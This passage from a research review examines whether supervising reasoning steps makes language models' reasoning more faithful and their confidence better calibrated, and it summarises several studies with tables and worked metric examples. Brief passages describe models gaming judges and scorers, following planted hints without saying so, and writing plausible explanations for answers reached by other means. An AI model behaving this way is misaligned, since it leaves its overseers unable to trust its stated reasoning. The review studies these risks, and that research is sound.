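A model may raise its score by learning what the judge rewards. Using a second judge, as Nie and colleagues did, guards against the quirks of a single judge. A stricter test would measure something that training didn't reward at all.

Zhang and colleagues did this by leaving each stage of medical reasoning out of the reward in turn. The last column shows the score for a stage when training rewarded only the other four:

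| Stage | Before training | All five stages rewarded | This stage not rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 82.3 | 85.8 | 82.6 |
| Acquire | 27.1 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| Appraise | 23.5 | 44.9 | 35.6 |
| Apply | 20.6 | 38.8 | 30.3 |
| Assess | 6.6 | 17.5 | 9.1 |

More than half of the gain remained for acquiring, appraising and applying evidence, but very little remained for asking a clear question or assessing the final decision. Those three middle stages are closely related, so a model that learns to appraise evidence will probably apply it better too. The reward for correct answers may also have contributed.

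Swaroop and colleagues also disturbed the reasoning in two ways that training had not used. They either replaced a step and kept all the later ones, or cut the reasoning off before a step. Scores on both tests rose for every model and set of questions. For Qwen3-8B on school mathematics, the replacement score rose from 0.43 to 0.75 and the cutoff score from 3.47 to 4.66. So the models hadn't just learned to react to irrelevant facts, although all three tests measure how sensitive an answer is to damaged text.

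Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. Training with CoT Gradient didn't make the model less likely to follow the hints, but when it followed one, the hint's number appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time. With ordinary training, such mentions became rarer as training went on. The number alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that copies a hint may write it down as its own result. But explicit acknowledgements of the hint also held steady with CoT Gradient and declined with ordinary training.

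Some gains therefore extend beyond the exact measure used in training, but they have mostly stayed within one property. None of the studies that rewarded correct or supported steps reports whether answers came to depend more on those steps.

Nie and colleagues came closest to testing whether supervising reasoning steps makes reasoning more faithful. They left out steps to find the sentences that seemed most relevant to each answer, then checked those sentences against the passage. When the DeepSeek model answered correctly, the share of these sentences that the passage didn't support fell from 19.3% to 5.0%. The key sentences became more reliable, but this doesn't show that more of the reasoning affected the answers, because the team removed steps only to choose which sentences to check.

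A model may still produce its visible thoughts by one mechanism and its answer by another. Rewarding supported steps could make this worse, since a model could learn to write a well-sourced explanation for an answer it had reached some other way. More generally, any scoring of reasoning text during training can make the text less informative if the model learns to write what the scorer approves of.

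None of these studies tests whether training on human process records makes a model's reasoning more faithful. In each study, models wrote the steps that received feedback, even where people marked those steps or helped write the criteria.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could train one model on think-aloud transcripts and another on the same amount of finished work, then alter each model's reasoning and compare how the answers change. MIRI planned a similar editing test for its stories but published no results.

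## Whether supervising reasoning steps improves calibration

A reader can't tell from correct reasoning how far to trust the model that wrote it. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, feedback on steps reduced reasoning mistakes, but a model that makes fewer mistakes may be just as confident in those it still makes.

### Whether finished text teaches overconfidence

Finished text leaves out its authors' doubts along with their failed attempts. A mathematician may spend a month unsure whether a lemma is true, but once she has proved it, she states it in her paper without hesitation. A model trained on such papers might learn to sound sure whether or not it has good grounds. If so, drafts and recordings of people thinking aloud could help, since they include both the doubts and whether they proved justified.

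Training a model on drafts or think-aloud transcripts could plausibly make it better calibrated than training it on finished work, but no published study seems to have compared the two directly. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) comes closest, tracing a model's stated confidence back to its training data. It retrieves training examples related to a question and its answer, and others related to the request for confidence and the reply, then compares how strongly each group influenced the stated confidence. This could show whether the confidence depends on text about the subject or on common ways of expressing confidence, but not whether it would have changed if the training data had included the doubts that finished text leaves out.

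Miscalibration may have other causes. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, attributes it to imitation itself, because an expert may know more than the model that copies her. For example, a doctor who has seen an X-ray writes "this is pneumonia". A model trained on her notes without the X-ray learns to be as sure as she was. A keystroke log of the notes wouldn't help, because she had no doubts for it to record.

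Later training may also cause overconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examined models tuned to follow instructions and found a small group of internal components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. Earlier research cited in the paper found that instruction-tuned models are often more overconfident than the pre-trained models they came from. This is evidence against finished text being the main cause, since the pre-trained models had already learned from nearly all of it. Tuning might still amplify a tendency that began in pre-training, and comparing the same model at successive stages of training would help to separate the two effects.

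### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers five questions and states its confidence in each answer:

| Answer | Confidence, c | Result, z | Squared error, (c − z)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Right (1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Wrong (0) | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Right (1) | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.7 | Right (1) | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.2 | Wrong (0) | 0.04 |

For all N answers, the Brier score is

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)² = 1.04/5 = 0.208

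Almost four-fifths of it comes from the one confident mistake.

For expected calibration error (ECE), we sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If bin b contains n_b answers,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

One of the two answers at 0.9 was right, a gap of 0.4. Both answers at 0.7 were right, a gap of 0.3, and the one at 0.2 was wrong, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is therefore (2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2)/5 = 0.32.

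The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If one wide bin held the four answers at 0.7 and 0.9, its average confidence would be 0.8 and its accuracy 0.75. The overconfidence and underconfidence would mostly cancel, and the ECE would fall to 0.08 even though the model's answers and confidence levels were the same. Real studies use far more answers, but researchers still have to choose the bins.

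Researchers use AUROC to measure whether a model is more confident when it is right, which neither of the other two measures shows directly. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here it is 3.5 out of 6 pairs, or 0.58, little better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A study may measure a reasoning model's confidence in its own answers or a process reward model's estimate of another model's chance of success. Improving the process reward model's estimates doesn't by itself improve the reasoning model's calibration, just as a tutor may judge a pupil's chances accurately while the pupil remains overconfident.

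### Rewarding a margin in confidence

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, tried to improve the reasoner. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using this procedure:

1. The model reasons about a mathematics problem.
2. The software cuts the reasoning off at several points. At each cut it makes the model answer immediately, four times, and records the share of correct answers, Y.
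3. A small probe network reads the model's internal state at the cut and estimates that share. Its estimate, C, serves as the model's confidence.
4. The model earns a reward for its final answer, plus or minus a small amount that depends on C.

The probe learns to match Y. The reward trains the reasoning model to reason in ways that let the probe tell promising positions from poor ones using the model's internal state.

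Wang and colleagues compared four ways to calculate the reward. In each, R is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the weight λ is 0.1. As an invented example, suppose there are three cuts, the last at the end of the reasoning. The values of Y are 0, 0.25 and 1, the probe's estimates are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the final answer is correct.

| Reward | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
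| Squared error at the end | R − λ(Y − C)² | 0.996 |
| Margin at the end | R + λC if the answer is right, otherwise R | 1.08 |
| Squared error at every cut | R − λ · average of (Y − C)² | 0.994 |
| Margin between cuts | R + λ · (average C where Y ≥ ½ − average C where Y < ½) | 1.04 |

The last row is RLCM, the paper's own method. In the example, the margin is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If every cut falls on the same side of ½, the missing average counts as zero.

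A squared-error penalty trains the model to give the right estimate at every cut, while a margin trains it only to be more confident at the better cuts. If all three estimates in the example rose by 0.1, the average squared error would grow from 0.064 to 0.098, but the margin would still be 0.4. Wang and colleagues argue that exact targets are noisy and compete with learning to solve the problem. When they changed the weight on a squared-error reward, accuracy and calibration tended to move in opposite directions. With the margin, weights from 0.05 to 0.5 made little difference to either.

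Maximising a margin cannot by itself produce calibrated confidence, because the margin is largest when confidence is 1 at every good cut and 0 at every bad one, even if the true chances are 75% and 25%. Calibration has to come from the probe's own training, which penalises estimates that differ from Y.

The comparison of the four rewards is the best evidence here that supervising intermediate points improves calibration, since the team used the same kind of probe and the same weight each time. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

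| Reward | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the end | 56.4%, 0.200 | 49.6%, 0.224 | 36.6%, 0.317 |
| Margin at the end | 52.6%, 0.126 | 45.6%, 0.122 | 32.8%, 0.201 |
| Squared error at every cut | 54.9%, 0.100 | 49.3%, 0.064 | 35.0%, 0.171 |
| Margin between cuts | 56.0%, 0.068 | 49.2%, 0.061 | 36.0%, 0.123 |

Applying the squared error at every cut instead of only at the end reduced ECE by 46% to 71% but slightly lowered accuracy. Replacing the squared error with the margin reduced ECE further and recovered most of the lost accuracy on two of the three tests. Applying feedback at every cut therefore mattered more than the choice between squared error and margin.

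The benefit looks smaller against other baselines. Over five sets of mathematics problems, the model had an average accuracy of 54.3% and an average ECE of 0.101 before training. Rewarding answers alone changed these to 62.1% and 0.130, while RLCM changed them to 61.8% and 0.091. RLCM's improvement in ECE over the original model came entirely from the two AIME tests, and ECE on the other three sets was the same or slightly worse. A rival method that rewards calibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than RLCM on MATH-500 (0.065 compared with 0.133), but its average over the five sets was much worse, at 0.189.

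RLCM also had the lowest ECE on tests of programming, logic and science, although it had trained mostly on mathematics. But rewarding answers alone improved calibration on all three too, so outcome rewards don't always make a model more overconfident. Some of the differences may also come from the probes, because RLCM's probe learned alongside the model throughout training, while the team fitted the probes for the original and answer-only models afterwards, using 80 problems.

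When the model made several attempts at a problem, weighting each answer's vote by its confidence score raised average accuracy to 74.8%, from 73.3% with a simple majority vote. The same weighting raised the answer-only model's accuracy by 0.4 points.

Wang and colleagues call their method process supervision, but nobody judged whether any step was correct. Y measures whether the model could answer if it stopped at that point, so a correct start to a long solution may get zero. The results therefore don't show how judging the correctness of each step, as Lightman and colleagues did, would affect calibration. They also concern confidence that a probe extracts from the network, and the trained model might give a different number if a user asked how sure it was. The team didn't measure that for RLCM.

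### Step scorers that expect too much success

Developers often read a process reward model's scores as probabilities of success. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. They had a model write eight solutions to each problem, then finish the problem eight more times from the end of every step in each solution. They estimated the chance of success at each step as the share of those eight completions that reached the right answer, so three correct completions gave 3/8, or 0.375. They then compared this estimate with the reward model's score.

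Unlike Y in the margin experiment, this measure lets the model keep reasoning, so a sound but incomplete start can score well. But eight completions give only a rough estimate. If the true chance is 50%, the measured share is typically off by about 18 percentage points.

The team's main scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was often far too optimistic. The table gives its ECE for three of the six models whose solutions it scored, before and after a correction:

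| Model writing the solutions | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

For the distilled DeepSeek model on AIME problems, overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error. The near-perfect error of 0.004 for Llama means little because Llama solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a scorer could do equally well by always predicting failure.

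To correct the scores, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the scorer on completions from 500 training problems. They replaced its single output with three quantiles: a low estimate that the true chance should exceed nine times in ten, a middle one and a high one. For a predicted quantile r at level β and a measured chance p, the training penalty is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p).

For the low estimate, β is 0.1. The penalty is 0.18 for an estimate that is 0.2 too high but only 0.02 for one that is 0.2 too low, so the scorer learns to give low estimates. The table above uses the middle estimate. Simpler corrections that adjust all scores by the same rule worked for some weak models but often failed on AIME, because the scorer's error varied from problem to problem.

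Overestimates matter when software uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a probability G of at least one success is

n = log(1 − G) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

Reaching a 99% chance of at least one right answer takes seven attempts if each has a 0.5 chance of being right, but 90 if each has a 0.05 chance. If a scorer gave 0.5 when the true chance was 0.05, the software would stop after seven attempts, with only a 30% chance that any of them was right.

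Park and colleagues observed this with a limit of 64 attempts per problem. With the original scores, the software made barely more than one attempt on each. With the corrected scores, it used 31% of the limit for the distilled DeepSeek model on MATH-500 and reached 85.7% accuracy, close to the 86.4% from all 64 attempts. On AIME problems, it used 96% of the limit, so it saved almost no attempts.

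A badly calibrated scorer can still choose well among finished solutions. If it gives the right solution 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90, it picks correctly even when both scores are far too high. The success of process reward models at selecting solutions is therefore not evidence that their scores are calibrated.

### Where a scorer's error comes from

The chance of success depends on who finishes the solution, and an ordinary process reward model doesn't receive that information. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, published in October, used this fact to divide the error into two parts:

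r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here r is the score, q₁ is the chance that the model that produced the scorer's training data succeeds, and q₂ is the chance that the model now solving the problem succeeds. Suppose the score is 0.8, and from this point the first model would succeed 70% of the time and the second only 40%. The total error is 0.4, of which 0.1 is the scorer's error on the first model and 0.3 comes from the change of model. It is a little misleading to call the second part the scorer's error, because no single score could be right for both models.

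The team tested for both parts on mathematics problems with images. When the labels came from the same source as the training data, errors on familiar kinds of problem varied but centred on zero. Errors were much larger on geometry problems kept out of training. When a weaker model finished the solutions, the scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems.

Their remedy gives one scorer several output heads, each with its own estimate. To address the scorer's own mistakes, a small network learns how much weight to give each head for a given solution, using data that the heads weren't trained on. The method then shifts some weight toward the heads with lower estimates, to allow for a weaker solver. Over four tests, the average ECE fell from 0.257 for a standard scorer to 0.186, and the Brier score fell from 0.209 to 0.173. Choosing the best of 16 solutions with the new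 scores raised accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%.

The downward shift assumes that the scores are too high. If a stronger model were solving the problems, q₁ − q₂ would be negative and the shift could increase the error. Park and colleagues avoid this by measuring how often the model succeeds, but that requires many completions.

These corrections apply to one model's estimates of another model's success, and they don't change how confident a reasoning model is in its own answers. GPT-4.1 was also estimating others' success when it overestimated chemistry students.

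### Choosing examples to correct stated confidence

Users are most likely to see the confidence that a model states in words or numbers. In September 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reported that three open models mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, whether their answers were right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of their responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

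Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because a model gets feedback only on the confidence values it states. If it states 0.3 in one answer out of 1,000, and training uses eight attempts per question, it will get feedback on that value for fewer than 1% of questions. Even after training with a reward for calibration, one model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easy one, although its accuracy was 39 points lower.

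The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The team had Qwen3-8B answer about 37,000 mathematics questions 50 times each and replaced the confidence in each response with

c = ½q + ½z,

where q is the share of the 50 answers that were right, and z is 1 if this answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model solved a question 20 times out of 50, a right answer gets 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The target therefore reflects both the difficulty of the question and the result of the particular attempt.

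About 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, so the team selected 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values. The model learned to state the confidence in every example but to imitate the reasoning only in those with correct answers.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Rewards for answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.515 |
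| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| Rewards for answers and calibration | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then the same rewards | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.182 |

Fine-tuning on the selected examples more than halved the model's calibration error on mathematics, and combining it with reinforcement learning worked best. Outside mathematics, fine-tuning alone made the model slightly worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61. The combination raised AUROC to 0.71.

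All these targets came from final answers, so the results show that outcome labels can make stated confidence much better calibrated without any feedback on steps. The team also tried targets from a language model that graded each whole response, including whether its reasoning was sound. Those targets gave a Brier score of 0.323 on mathematics, worse than the 0.177 from the mixture of q and z, which was based on how often the model was right.

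When the examples were balanced to include equal numbers for each confidence value, the model's three most common values accounted for 47% of its answers, compared with 92% without balancing. Balancing improved ECE but slightly worsened the Brier score, so its main benefit was to give reinforcement learning more confidence values to work with.

The team also varied what the model learned from right and wrong answers:

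| What the model learned from | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence, right answers only | 59.9% | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| Reasoning and confidence, all answers | 58.5% | 0.190 | 0.169 |
| Confidence only, all answers | 43.6% | 0.210 | 0.174 |
| Reasoning from right answers, confidence from all | 58.5% | 0.173 | 0.142 |

The first row most resembles finished text because it leaves out the failures. Adding the confidence values from wrong answers, but not their reasoning, reduced ECE from 0.170 to 0.142. This modestly supports the idea that a model needs examples of failure to learn when its answers are likely to be wrong. But the failures were the model's own, and each came with a confidence value based on 50 attempts, which a person's abandoned draft would not have.
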